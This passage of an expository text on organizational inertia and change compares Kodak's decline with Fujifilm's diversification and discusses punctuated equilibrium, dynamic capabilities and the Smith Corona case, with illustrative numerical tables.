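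The published article puts more weight on the competition. Kodak won more than half of the market for high-volume copiers by 1978. But Xerox had 13,500 salespeople when Kodak entered the market, and Kodak had at most 500. Xerox improved its machines, IBM joined the high-volume market, and Kodak's share fell below 20 percent by 1984. Kodak sold its copier sales and service business in 1996.

Both explanations may be partly true. Kodak's chief executive said in 1975 that the company would enter the market "in an orderly way". He may have been reluctant to adopt an unfamiliar business model, or he may have known how long it takes to train thousands of technicians. The basic facts had hardly changed, but the draft's best example of inertia became mainly a story about a strong competitor.

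### Why the effort was not enough

Vinokurova and Kapoor's 2022 draft gives three reasons for Kodak's failure, one of which is that managers wanted new businesses to match film's profits. Film had profit margins of around 80 percent, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with This Picture*. Kodak's digital projects lost $440 million in 1997, the year Fisher had expected them to break even. Its professional digital cameras led the field technically but still had not made a profit by 2002.

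Another reason was uncertainty about who would buy digital products, what they would use them for, and how a company could make money from them. The Photo CD, for example, was well suited to real estate agents and professional photographers, but Kodak marketed it to families because its consumer division had the most money to spend. When such a product lost money, managers could not easily tell whether the idea was bad, the product was being sold to the wrong people, or it had launched too early.

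The last reason was what Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor call an "illusion of resilience". In a 2016 article, they argued that how quickly a new technology replaces an old one depends partly on the other products each needs. If those products hold back the new technology and the old one has little room to improve, the old one seems secure for years but can collapse quickly once the obstacles disappear.

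Early digital photography faced many obstacles. Some professional digital cameras in the early 1990s needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Home computers had too little memory and processing power for large image files, and printing a full-page color photo in 1996 could take ten minutes. Kodak could build better cameras, but it depended on other companies to solve many of the other problems.

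Sales figures can mislead managers in this situation. Suppose a market grows by 5 percent a year, and the new technology's share starts at 1 percent and doubles every year.

| Year | Total market | New technology's share | Sales of the old technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 99 |
| 1 | 105 | 2% | 103 |
| 2 | 110 | 4% | 106 |
| 3 | 116 | 8% | 107 |
| 4 | 122 | 16% | 102 |
| 5 | 128 | 32% | 87 |
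| 6 | 134 | 64% | 48 |

Sales of the old technology reach a record in year 3, then fall by more than half over the next three years. A manager who waits for a clear drop in sales will have only a year or two to replace most of the company's business.

Kodak's own forecast had been about right, so "illusion" may be the wrong word. Its managers knew film would decline, but they had to justify about two decades of losses on digital products while film was still making money. Fisher said they had expected digital to arrive quickly and needed an interim strategy when it did not.

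The published article drops the term and emphasizes the short-term cost of new businesses and the scrutiny that cost attracted. In 1992, one financial analyst complained about Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was costing $200 million to $400 million a year. In a draft dated June 2022, Vinokurova and Kapoor also named adjustment costs and luck. All of these factors could have mattered, but one company's history offers little basis for ranking them.

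Treating film's high profits as an alternative to inertia is also problematic. Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft lists commitment to existing performance measures among the organizational causes of inertia, and expecting a digital camera to earn as much as film looks like an example. In Leonard-Barton's terms, this expectation could be a rigidity in Kodak's managerial systems. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that Kodak ignored digital photography than against the claim that Kodak's past held it back.

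### How Fujifilm replaced its film business

Fujifilm depended on photography almost as heavily as Kodak did. Shigetaka Komori, who became its president in 2000 and chief executive in 2003, writes in his 2015 memoir, *Innovating Out of Crisis*, that photographic products made up about 60 percent of sales in 2000 and an even larger share of profit. He recalls that demand for film was soon falling by 20 to 30 percent a year, and that he had the company's researchers list its technologies and look for markets where they could be useful.

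Fujifilm cut costs while it looked for new business. In January 2006 it announced 5,000 job cuts in photography. That October it dropped "Photo" from its old name, Fuji Photo Film.

Fujifilm's move into display materials used one of its oldest skills. It had long made the clear, smooth base of photographic film from a plastic called cellulose triacetate, and liquid-crystal screens need a similar film to protect the layers that polarize light. Fujifilm became the largest producer of this protective film and expanded its factories in the 2000s as flat televisions replaced bulky ones.

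The links to cosmetics and medicine were looser. Fujifilm launched its Astalift skin care line in 2007. It pointed out that film contains gelatin, which comes from collagen, and that chemicals that keep photos from fading might also protect skin. In 2008 it bought control of the drug company Toyama Chemical. Cosmetics remained a small part of Fujifilm's sales, though the skin cream is often the most memorable part of the story.

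Copiers mattered far more. Fujifilm had owned half of Fuji Xerox, a joint venture with Xerox, since 1962, and raised its stake to 75 percent in 2001. Its reported sales then rose from about ¥1.4 trillion to ¥2.4 trillion in a single year, largely because it could now include all of Fuji Xerox's sales in its own. Comparing Fujifilm's sales before and after the collapse of film therefore overstates how much new business it created after 2000.

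Fujifilm earned a record operating profit of about ¥207 billion in the year to March 2008. Two years later, after the financial crisis and another expensive round of restructuring, it reported an operating loss. Komori describes most of this difficulty in his account of a planned transformation, but a chief executive writing after a success has an obvious reason to make his decisions look wiser than they seemed at the time. Scholars who cite Fujifilm as a model of dynamic capabilities face a similar problem, because they already know the outcome.

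### What separated the two companies

The two companies differed in several ways that could have affected the result.

| | Kodak | Fujifilm |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Debt of $9.5 billion in 1993, and a cash shortage by 2012 | Large cash reserves and little debt in 2000 |
| Related skills | Film chemistry, sensors, copiers, and a library of 500,000 chemical compounds | Film chemistry, film base for displays, and copiers through Fuji Xerox |
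| Diversification | Bought a drug company in 1988 and sold it in 1994; sold its copier business in 1996 | In copiers from 1962; expanded in displays, cosmetics and drugs in the 2000s |
| Home market and owners | Led the American market; under pressure from Wall Street | Led the Japanese market; less exposed to short-term pressure from investors |

Kodak diversified early. It bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion in 1988, twenty years before Fujifilm bought Toyama. By 1991 its health division, which included Sterling, brought in about a quarter of Kodak's revenue and earnings. But Kodak had borrowed heavily to pay for Sterling, some promising drugs did poorly in trials, and a wave of mergers created much larger rivals. Fisher later said that Kodak's chemical, photography and drug businesses all needed capital, but that only film generated significant cash.

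Kodak sold the parts of Sterling in 1994 for about $6.2 billion, slightly less than it had paid after adjusting for inflation. It also spun off Eastman Chemical, the subsidiary founded to supply chemicals for making film. These moves reduced its debt but left it more dependent on photography just before film collapsed. In 2007 Kodak sold its medical imaging business, while Fujifilm kept and expanded its own.

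The two companies therefore changed different parts of their core. After 1993, Kodak kept its purpose and most of its customers but tried to replace its technology. Fujifilm kept much of its technology and found other customers for it. Fujifilm's approach may have been easier because its chemists and factories could keep doing similar work, while little of what Kodak knew about making film helped it make cameras cheaply. The contrast isn't complete, since Fujifilm also sold digital cameras and Kodak tried to use its knowledge of ink and chemistry in home printers.

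Those printers, introduced in 2007, show that Kodak could give up even the business model it had used since the nineteenth century, which was to sell cheap cameras and expensive film. It charged about $50 more than its competitors for a printer and half as much for ink. But Kodak had to fund this plan while also paying to close film factories, and smartphones soon let people share photos without printing them.

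The difference in ownership is a plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to measure. Kodak cut its dividend by more than two-thirds in 2003 to pay for its digital plans, and its shares fell sharply. Japanese companies generally faced less shareholder pressure, although foreign investors held a large share of Fujifilm by then. Fujifilm's location may also have helped, because most makers of flat screens were in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

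### What two companies can and cannot show

The collapse of film alone does not explain Kodak's failure, because Fujifilm survived it. Kodak failed despite having foresight and a large research budget, so those were not enough to save a film company.

We can't tell from comparing Fujifilm with Kodak which of Fujifilm's advantages mattered most, because it had more cash, a large copier business, a profitable use for its film base and more patient investors all at the same time. Nor do we know whether it would have survived if one of these had been missing. Komori's leadership is even harder to judge, since nobody knows what another chief executive would have done with the same advantages.

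Two other film makers provide limited evidence about why Fujifilm survived. Konica Minolta announced its withdrawal from film and cameras in 2006 and survived. Agfa-Gevaert of Belgium sold its consumer film business in 2004 and also survived, but the business it sold was insolvent within a year. Both survivors had other substantial businesses before film collapsed, which suggests that having those businesses mattered more than anything a company could invent during the crisis. But Konica Minolta, like Fujifilm, was Japanese, made copiers and produced film for displays, so comparing the two can't show which of these advantages mattered for Fujifilm.

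### Where the companies stand in 2026

Kodak emerged from bankruptcy in 2013 as a much smaller company. It had more than 145,000 employees in the 1980s and now has a few thousand. A study that counted only closures would still record both Kodak and Fujifilm as survivors.

Fujifilm's profit fell year over year to ¥37.4 billion (about $250 million at ¥150 to the dollar) in the first quarter of its current financial year, according to dpa-AFX's *FUJIFILM Holdings Corporation Bottom Line Drops In Q1* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Kodak (2026) reported net income of $21 million on revenue of $276 million.

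Kodak's recent growth has come from businesses similar to Fujifilm's. Revenue from its advanced materials and chemicals division, which includes film, rose 21 percent to $99 million, and the division produced $21 million of Kodak's $31 million in operating earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Printing brought in $165 million but earned only $1 million by the same measure. In 2020 Kodak also returned to pharmaceuticals, setting up a division to make ingredients for generic drugs. In April 2026 it announced a new color film for motion pictures.

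## Punctuated equilibrium as a model of organizational change

After decades of relying mainly on film, Fujifilm remade itself within a few years. In 1985 Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli proposed that organizations normally change this way, with long stable periods broken by short upheavals. Their model takes its name, punctuated equilibrium, from a 1972 theory by the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that species stay much the same for very long periods and change mostly in short bursts.

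### Convergence and reorientation

During the stable periods, which Tushman and Romanelli called convergence, an organization makes many small changes that make its strategy, structure, distribution of power, and controls (how it measures and rewards work) fit together better. A hotel chain that competes on price might first simplify its rooms, then centralize purchasing, promote the managers who are best at saving money, and pay them bonuses for low costs. Each step makes the chain better at running cheap hotels but harder to turn into a luxury chain.

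In the short periods, called reorientations, all four features change together. *A Model of Organizational Change* (Frechette and Spital, 1991) quotes a warning by Tushman and colleagues that the consistency behind a company's success can become "the seeds of failure" if its environment changes. Performance then falls and pressure builds until the organization transforms itself. *Organizational Change and Development* (Weick and Quinn, 1999) gives the example of Apple, whose strategy, structure and culture changed abruptly several times as leadership passed from Steve Jobs to three successors and then back to him.

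### Why changing one part at a time might fail

The model implies that piecemeal change fails because each part of an organization is kept in place by the others. Suppose a factory makes standard shirts on an assembly line and pays its workers by the shirt. Made-to-measure shirts have become more profitable, but they require tailors who each sew a whole shirt and are paid by the hour so that they don't rush. The table gives invented profits for every combination.

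| What the factory changes | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Pay | 80 |
| Organization of work | 70 |
| Product | 60 |
| Organization of work and pay | 70 |
| Product and pay | 55 |
| Product and organization of work | 85 |
| All three | 130 |

Each change lowers profit when made alone. Made-to-measure orders clog the assembly line, for example, and hourly pay slows it down. A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that raise profit will never reach 130. A laboratory in the competency trap could escape by practising the new method for long enough, but here practice doesn't help unless the other parts change too.

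The factory could still change gradually if its managers planned all three steps and accepted two bad years. The best order is work, then product, then pay, which brings in 70, 85 and 130 in successive years, a total of 285. Changing everything at once would bring in 390 over the same three years, minus the cost of the upheaval, so it is better unless the upheaval costs more than 105, slightly more than a normal year's profit. The gradual route may be safer if an upheaval is likely to close the factory, which some population studies suggest core changes can do.

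The order also matters. If the factory changed its product first and its pay second, it would earn 115 in the first two years instead of 155. Amis, Slack and Hinings (2004), in *The pace, sequence, and linearity of radical change*, found something similar when they followed Canadian national sports organizations for 12 years. Organizations had to change certain high-impact elements early to complete a radical transformation, but rapid change on a wide scale did not determine whether they completed it. This suggests that the parts of an organization are linked but don't all have to change at once.

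### Agreement and disagreement with structural inertia

*Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (Meyer, Brooks and Goes, 1990) sorts theories of change by whether they describe single firms or whole industries, and by whether the change is gradual or abrupt. It classes Hannan and Freeman's theory as one of evolution, in which an industry changes gradually although its firms are relatively inert. It classes Tushman and Romanelli's as one of metamorphosis, in which a firm is inert most of the time but periodically transforms itself.

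Both theories therefore expect long stable periods and largely agree on their causes, but they differ on what happens when the environment shifts. Hannan and Freeman expect change to come mainly through selection, while Tushman and Romanelli expect more firms to transform themselves, usually in a crisis or under a new chief executive. O'Reilly and Tushman accordingly group punctuated equilibrium with theories of adaptation.

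The term "punctuated equilibrium" is misleading when applied to change within an existing organization. In Eldredge and Gould's biological theory, most change occurs when a new species branches off from an old one, which is more like founding a new company than reforming an existing one.

The model also assumes that a new stable period will follow the upheaval. Meyer and colleagues had planned to study how 30 hospitals adjusted to changes in their environment. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, three were acquired and seven changed chief executives. The researchers gave up their original framework, which assumed that organizations were seeking a new equilibrium, because the industry had no equilibrium for them to reach.

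### The minicomputer test

Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the model on 25 American minicomputer makers founded between 1967 and 1969. They counted a company as transformed when its strategy, structure and distribution of power had all changed substantially, and called the transformation revolutionary if all three changes fell within two years. A large majority of the transformations were revolutionary. Small changes did not accumulate into transformations. Major shifts in the environment and new chief executives made transformations more likely.

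This result depends partly on what counts as a short period. If a company changes each of the three features once in ten years, at independent random times, the chance that all three changes fall within one such period rises quickly with the period's length.

| Period allowed | Chance that all three changes fall within it |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| 4 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 50% |

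If the minicomputer makers changed each feature about once a decade, chance can't explain why most transformations took less than two years. But if they changed each feature once every four years, about half of the transformations would take less than two years by chance. A two-year limit is a weaker test in a fast-moving industry, such as minicomputers, than in a slow one.

Two years is also long enough to include fairly gradual change. If the shirt factory changed one part every nine months, the change would take 18 months and still count as revolutionary.

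Researchers also disagree about which features have to change for a company to count as transformed. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Versus Strategic Reorientation*, require a change in strategy and in at least two of structure, power and controls. A company that kept its structure could therefore count as transformed in their study but not in Romanelli and Tushman's.

Even if changes really do cluster in time, that doesn't show that piecemeal change fails. A new chief executive may change strategy, structure and the distribution of power within a year only because the last one refused to change any of them, and each change might have worked on its own.

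*Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005) repeated the test in a less turbulent industry, using 50 American bank holding companies from 1975 to 1995. Both revolutionary and more gradual transformations were common, and revolutionary transformation had no significant effect on a bank's later performance. Sudden change may therefore be typical of minicomputer makers but not the only or best way for organizations in general to transform.

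### Crises and new leaders

Firestone's restructuring under an outsider, after years of trouble, is what the model predicts. The banks fit it less well, because a severe fall in performance made revolutionary transformation less likely, although an outside chief executive and major shifts in regulation made it more likely. Haveman and colleagues also found that regulatory shocks weakened inertia among hospitals and savings associations.

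The finding about performance is surprising if, as *Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation* in MIT Sloan Management Review claims, few companies transform willingly and most start only when a downturn pushes them. Perhaps a moderate decline motivates managers to change, while a severe one leaves them too little money to do so. Weick and Quinn describe a study by Huber and colleagues in which companies made more changes to their dealings with the outside world both when growth fell and when it rose. Companies may put off risky changes until they can afford them.

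The effect of new leaders is hard to measure because a change of leadership is often part of the transformation. If researchers count new senior managers as a change in the distribution of power, a chief executive who brings in a new team has already made one of the changes being measured. In *Executive succession, strategic reorientation and performance growth*, a study of the American cement industry, Tushman and Rosenkopf (1996) argue that replacing either the chief executive or the senior team alone encourages gradual change, while replacing both triggers abrupt change.

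Companies may transform themselves more successfully if they keep their chief executive. Virany, Tushman and Romanelli (1992), in *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments*, studied 59 minicomputer makers founded between 1968 and 1971. Companies that reoriented usually replaced their chief executive and much of the senior team. A smaller group replaced the team but kept the chief executive, and did better in the long run. Virany and colleagues think the chief executive preserved a link with what the company already did well. But boards are more likely to keep a chief executive whose company is doing well, so good performance may be why these chief executives stayed.

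### Project groups and their deadlines

Connie Gersick found a similar pattern in groups far too small to have departments. In 1988 she reported on eight project groups with deadlines from about a week to six months away. Each group settled on an approach early, often in its first meeting, and kept to it for about half of the available time. It then dropped much of that approach and adopted a new one, which it followed until the end. In a later experiment, groups of students who had an hour to design an advertisement also tended to change their approach about halfway through.

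The groups changed in response to the calendar, since they did so at about the same point in their projects whether they had days or months. Interlocking structures and controls also can't easily explain the groups' early stability, because the groups had so few of them. People may stick with a plan until something makes them reexamine it. If so, long stability followed by sudden change is weak evidence that the parts of an organization keep one another from changing.

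Eight groups are a small sample, and most organizations have no final deadline and so no midpoint. But they do have budget years and product launches, which managers can use to reconsider a plan before a crisis forces them to.

### Computer firms that changed continuously

In *The Art of Continuous Change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) argue that some companies use such a rhythm to keep changing without upheaval. They studied business units at six computer companies between 1993 and 1995. At three of them, an average of more than 90 percent of product development projects were on schedule. The other three had many late or troubled projects. At one of these, which the researchers called Wanderer, three of five projects were behind schedule.

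The successful managers gave people clear responsibilities and priorities but left them free to improvise on design, and had them talk to one another constantly. They explored the future cheaply, through experimental products, alliances with other companies and advice from futurists. They also moved people between projects at a regular pace, which one interviewee compared to Tarzan looking for the next vine while still swinging on the current one.

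Most new products don't change a company's core, so a steady stream of them is compatible with the long stable periods in Tushman and Romanelli's model. The most relevant case in Brown and Eisenhardt's study is Titan, a company that was moving from mainframes to networks of smaller computers. All ten of its projects were on schedule during this change in core technology, but the study was too short to show whether a recent reorientation had made this possible. Brown and Eisenhardt also mention that Hewlett-Packard changed from an instruments company into a computer company through continuous product innovation. That is a clearer example of gradual core change, although Hewlett-Packard was not one of the cases they analyzed.

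The contrast between good and bad methods may also be exaggerated. Brown and Eisenhardt collected data on nine business units but left out the three with middling results. They relied heavily on managers' own accounts of how they worked and how well their projects were going, and people on a successful project may remember its organization as better than it was.

Hannan and Freeman could reply that the successful companies were inert in the same sense as the armies in their example, which have peacetime and wartime routines. A regular rhythm and clear responsibilities would help a company change its products but might be hard to replace if they stopped working.

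### Episodic and continuous change

Weick and Quinn call the two patterns episodic change, which is infrequent, abrupt and intentional, and continuous change, which is ongoing and cumulative. They argue that the difference depends partly on the observer's distance. A distant observer sees years of routine and an occasional revolution, while someone inside the organization sees people constantly adjusting how they work. Romanelli and Tushman compared companies over long periods, and Brown and Eisenhardt visited offices and sat in on meetings, so each method made one pattern easier to see.

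How closely one looks at an organization doesn't settle whether small adjustments ever add up to a change in its core. Weick and Quinn think they can if the organization's units are closely linked, because an adjustment in one unit then spreads to others. In loosely linked organizations, such adjustments stay isolated. Tushman and Romanelli concluded nearly the opposite, that close links prevent gradual change.

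Both effects are possible in the shirt factory. If tailors start sewing whole shirts and the wage system punishes them for it, they may persuade the manager to change the wage system, or they may go back to the assembly line. The outcome probably depends on whether the people affected have any say over the part that causes the problem.

The two views also lead to different advice. For an inert organization, Weick and Quinn describe the psychologist Kurt Lewin's classic sequence of unfreezing old habits, making the change and freezing the new habits. For an organization that is already changing, they suggest freezing it first, which means working out what pattern its many adjustments form. Its leaders can then redirect that pattern and let people go back to improvising.

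According to *How Organizational Transformation Has Been Continuously Changing and Not Changing* (2017), strategy researchers have gradually shifted their attention from transformation toward continuous change. More recent work has begun to combine the two. *Opportunistic Change During a Punctuation*, a 2020s article in Organization Science, examines how front-line staff can drive bursts of incremental change during an upheaval. In the original model, incremental change happens during stable periods, and senior executives direct the upheavals. The article does not directly retest whether transformations are usually sudden, which was the minicomputer study's question. A burst of small changes on a hospital ward, for instance, could improve care considerably, but Romanelli and Tushman would not have counted it as a transformation if the hospital's strategy and distribution of power stayed the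 same.

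## Dynamic capabilities as the proposed remedy

An organization whose existing skills tend to hold it back might try to become skilled at changing. Strategy researchers call such a skill a dynamic capability. Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, defined it as a firm's ability to combine, build and rearrange internal and external competences in a rapidly changing environment.

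The idea starts from a view of firms that, as Teece and colleagues acknowledge, has much in common with organizational ecology. At least in the short run, firms are partly stuck with what they have. New skills take a long time to develop, and a firm can't buy a reputation or unwritten know-how. Even when an asset is for sale, its price usually reflects what it can earn, so buying it brings little gain.

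In 2007 Teece divided dynamic capabilities into sensing opportunities, seizing them, and reconfiguring the organization to fit them. A language school, for example, would sense an opportunity by noticing that hospitals need interpreters. It would seize the opportunity by funding an interpreting course and deciding how to charge for it. It would reconfigure by retraining teachers and dropping evening classes to make room. In these terms, Polaroid sensed digital photography early but was slow to seize it.

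### Ordinary capabilities and improvised change

Winter (2003), in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities*, distinguishes ordinary capabilities, which let a firm make a living in the short term, from dynamic capabilities, which extend, modify or create ordinary ones. Both consist of patterned activity, but a firm can also change without a pattern, which Winter calls ad hoc problem solving.

Teaching Spanish is an ordinary capability of a language school. The school has a dynamic capability if a small team surveys employers every spring, tests two new courses and launches the better one. If a flood closes the building and the staff spend a weekend moving every class online, that is ad hoc problem solving. The flood may change the school more than any new course does, so the size of a change doesn't show whether a dynamic capability produced it.

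Researchers disagree about which capabilities count as dynamic rather than ordinary. According to *A Case For Change*, from the Tuck School of Business, the strategy researcher Constance Helfat considers Walmart's and Starbucks' ability to keep opening stores dynamic because it transformed both companies. But Cristofaro, Giardino and Teece (2026) argue in *The historical evolution of dynamic capabilities*, a review of 140 articles, that what Helfat and Winter describe is not necessarily dynamic in Teece's sense. A company can open thousands of stores without changing its goals, technology or type of customer, so it could be excellent at opening stores and still be structurally inert.

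A dynamic capability is also a routine, and routines are hard to change. Schreyögg and Kliesch (2007) describe capabilities as complex patterns of behavior that store an organization's past experience. The language school might go on launching a course every year long after its students had switched to learning from apps, and Hannan and Freeman would then call it inert.

### Whether rivals can copy them

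Teece and colleagues think a firm's distinctive competences can give it an advantage because they take time to build and rivals can't simply buy them. Eisenhardt and Martin (2000) disagree in *Dynamic Capabilities*, arguing that dynamic capabilities are identifiable practices, such as ways of developing products or forming alliances, and that the effective versions have much in common across firms. Drug companies, for example, benefited from rewarding their scientists for publishing, which kept them in touch with outside research. Some companies already did this by chance, some picked it up from nearby universities, and others adopted it under new leaders, but most ended up doing it. If firms can find the same practice by different routes, any lasting advantage must come from the resources they build with it rather than from having it.

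This is good news for an organization that only wants to survive, such as a charity, because it can copy what works without having to be better at changing than its peers.

Eisenhardt and Martin also argue that the best form of a dynamic capability depends on how fast the market changes. Detailed, predictable procedures work when change is moderate, but a few simple rules work better in very fast markets. Yahoo's managers, for example, could make almost any alliance as long as it was not exclusive and the basic service was free to users. Intel allocated its manufacturing capacity by profit margin per silicon wafer. As margins on memory chips fell, this rule turned Intel into a microprocessor company well before its senior managers recognized the change.

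Intel's rule worked because its newer product was already more profitable. Kodak would have stayed with film if it had followed the same rule. Simple rules are also easy to forget, especially in firms that are growing fast and losing staff.

Teece's later work puts more weight on executives' judgment in decisions that can't be made routine. Judgment is harder for a rival to copy than a procedure. But to the extent that an organization's ability to change depends on an executive's judgment, the organization may lose that ability when the executive leaves.

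### Practices that organizations use to change

Eisenhardt and Martin draw on many earlier studies of such practices. In product development, successful firms typically form teams from several departments and have them share concrete experiences. A study of 18 projects at five large American firms found that visiting customers together was essential, and that relaying messages between departments was not enough. HP's DeskJet designers similarly changed their minds only after meeting shoppers themselves.

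Firms can also acquire new skills through alliances and acquisitions. In one study, having a dedicated alliance office predicted the success of a firm's alliances better than experience alone. Another study, of 241 acquisitions by 120 American firms, found that firms became better at acquisitions after a moderate number of small mistakes. Eisenhardt and Martin suggest this is because people pay too little attention to what they did right and become defensive after a large failure.

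But a firm can use these practices without changing its core. For example, a typewriter company with an excellent product development team may just make better typewriters.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed a structure called ambidexterity, which is meant to prevent this. One unit runs the existing business while another, with its own staff and ways of working, develops something new. The same senior leaders oversee both. Separation protects the new unit from the old one's core rigidities, and shared leadership gives it access to the old one's money, customers and expertise.

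In 2004 O'Reilly and Tushman reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. More than 90 percent of those with this structure reached their goals, compared with a quarter of those run within the existing organization. Such a large gap probably has other causes too, since companies may give their most promising projects a separate unit and more of their leaders' time. Kodak's separate digital units did not prevent its decline.

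### The circularity objection

Critics say the theory is circular, because researchers often infer a dynamic capability from success. If every company that survives an upheaval must have had dynamic capabilities, and every one that fails must have lacked them, no evidence could show that the capabilities don't help. Fujifilm, for example, succeeded in finding new uses for its chemistry, and it is easy to infer from that success alone that it had dynamic capabilities.

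Eisenhardt and Martin reply that researchers should define a dynamic capability by what it does to a firm's resources. An alliance office that regularly brings in new technology would then count as one whether or not the company makes money. Cristofaro and colleagues describe a similar answer from Zahra and others (2006), who say that managers use dynamic capabilities to try to change a firm's resources and sometimes fail. *The Essence of Dynamic Capabilities and their Measurement*, a review of how researchers measure the concept, also treats performance as only an indirect outcome. It adds that whether a firm has certain types of dynamic capability matters more than how much of one it has.

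These replies remove the circularity, but if every practice that alters resources counts as a dynamic capability, nearly all companies have them, including many that fail. Counting only effective practices would make the argument circular again. As with core rigidities, a fair test requires researchers to identify the capability before they know the outcome.

Researchers have also applied the term too broadly. Fernandes, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic capabilities and international performance*, pooled 61 articles on small and medium-sized firms and counted market orientation, or paying close attention to customers, as a dynamic capability. This attention may help a firm decide what to change, but it is not a practised ability to make the change. Seagate, for example, shelved its smaller disk drive because it listened closely to its customers.

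Cristofaro and colleagues find that debates about dynamic capabilities have persisted since the 1990s, including whether they are stable routines or flexible responses. They propose treating these disagreements as tensions that every firm must keep balancing. This may describe management fairly, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain both a firm that succeeds by sticking to its routines and one that succeeds by abandoning them. Teece, one of the co-authors, was reviewing his own theory, which the article calls the most comprehensive available on how firms sustain an advantage amid change.

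### Effects on performance

In *Dynamic Capabilities and Organizational Performance*, Fainshmidt, Pezeshkan and colleagues (2016) combined earlier studies and found that firms with stronger dynamic capabilities tended to perform better, with an average corrected correlation of 0.296. They also tested whether this link is stronger in industries where technology changes quickly, but did not find support for it.

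A correlation of that size means differences in dynamic capabilities account for about 9 percent of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of firms with above-average dynamic capabilities also have above-average performance, compared with 40 percent of the other firms.

*Revisiting The Role Of The Environment In The Capabilities–financial Performance Relationship* combined 115 studies and found that ordinary and dynamic capabilities had positive effects of similar size. On average, getting better at existing work seems as closely linked to profit as getting better at changing. Unlike Fainshmidt and colleagues, it found that both effects were stronger in changing environments.

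The two results may be compatible. In a 2014 study that Cristofaro and colleagues describe, dynamic capabilities helped most when change was moderate. Suppose they add 2 percentage points to profit margins in calm industries, 6 in moderately changing ones and 2 in turbulent ones. A researcher looking for a steady rise from calm to turbulent industries would find none, but one who compared calm industries with all the others would find a larger average gain in the others, 4 points against 2.

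None of these figures shows that dynamic capabilities cause good performance. Profitable firms can more easily afford an alliance office, and managers of a successful firm may overrate its ability to change. The evidence is also inconsistent. *An empirical assessment of the dynamic capabilities–performance relationship* (Pezeshkan, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2016) found support for the theory in 60 percent of the published tests it counted.

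How firms acquire these capabilities matters even more for an inert organization, because the remedy is of little use if the organization can't acquire it. *The extended dynamic capabilities model* points out that earlier meta-analyses had not examined this question.

### Smith Corona's attempts to change

In 1980 Smith Corona had about half of the American typewriter market and more than 4,000 employees. It closed in 2001. For *Trying to Become a Different Type of Company*, Danneels (2010) interviewed 17 of its senior managers and directors and read thousands of pages of press articles and company filings to find out how the company had tried to change.

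Smith Corona's move into electronics eventually succeeded. Most of its engineers were mechanical engineers, so it hired electrical engineers and in 1976 opened a laboratory in Connecticut, far from its factory in New York State. Engineering and manufacturing were separate but both reported to the division's chief executive, much as O'Reilly and Tushman would recommend. The first electronic typewriter came out in 1980 and cost $25 million to develop and launch, about an eighth of that year's sales. The typewriter had manufacturing problems, and the company lost money for five years. But by fiscal 1988 electronic typewriters and word processors had helped raise its operating margin to 19.5 percent.

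Smith Corona had closed the laboratory long before, in 1982, and moved its engineers next to the factory, where they mostly refined typewriters and word processors. This probably looked sensible for years, since the company was earning record profits from the electronics skills it already had.

When computers began to replace typewriters, Smith Corona had no new technology of its own to sell. It put its name on other companies' printers, fax machines, calculators and even desk lamps. In 1995, products unrelated to typewriters and word processors brought in $11.8 million of its $196.3 million in sales, or 6 percent. (Danneels elsewhere gives the share as 11.8 percent, apparently mistaking the dollar figure for a percentage.)

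Smith Corona also tried an alliance with the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, which agreed in 1990 to make personal computers under the Smith Corona name. Acer hoped that the brand and its network of shops would help it enter the American market. Reviewers liked the computers, which matched competitors' on price and performance, but few people bought them. The venture ended in June 1992, nine months after the launch, and Acer sold its next models under its own name.

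Danneels concludes that the managers misjudged their resources. Americans knew and trusted the Smith Corona name, but they associated it with typewriters. The managers kept trying to sell other products under that name and apparently never considered other uses for the company's skill at assembling mechanical and electronic parts. After going bankrupt in 1995, the company tried much the same strategy again, this time with a $10 million advertising campaign.

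This explanation risks being circular too, since the main evidence that the brand was worth little outside typewriters is that the other products failed. Danneels does have other evidence. Acer was the only technology company Smith Corona found that would trade its products for the use of the name, and potential buyers of Smith Corona cared mainly about its profitable business in ribbons and other supplies. But the failed products were also much like competitors' products, and large chains were putting the small shops loyal to Smith Corona out of business.

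Better judgment might not have saved the company. Its assembly skills may have had no profitable use elsewhere, and 15 years later one former chief operating officer still did not know what the next big idea should have been. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle at first, since directors recalled that management never asked the largest shareholder for more.

Smith Corona had used most of the recommended practices: a separate unit, new products, an alliance, and the sale of factories it no longer needed. So these practices are not enough if managers don't know which of their resources have other uses. The company's success with electronics may not have reflected a dynamic capability in Winter's sense, since it built a new technological skill only once in the two decades that Danneels studied.

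### What a standing ability to change costs

Winter argues that dynamic capabilities are worth having only if they bring more than they cost, compared with improvising. An organization has to pay for them every year, including the years when it doesn't need to change. They pay for themselves if

changes per year × saving per change > yearly cost of the capability.

The table applies this to two imaginary organizations. The large one has ten times the budget of the small one and costs ten times as much to reorganize, but it needs only three people to look for opportunities and prepare for change, compared with one person at the small organization.

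| | Small organization | Large organization |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $2 million | $20 million |
| Yearly cost of the capability | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost of an improvised core change | $600,000 | $6 million |
| Cost of a practised core change | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Saving per change | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Longest gap between changes at which the capability pays | 2.7 years | 8.9 years |

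If both organizations need a core change every five years, the large one should keep a standing ability to change and the small one should improvise.

The capability is worth more if improvising is more likely to close the organization. Suppose it also cuts the small organization's risk of closing at each change from 20 to 10 percent, and the organization's funders value its survival at $2 million. The capability then saves another $200,000 per change on average, and is worth its cost as long as changes are no more than four years apart.

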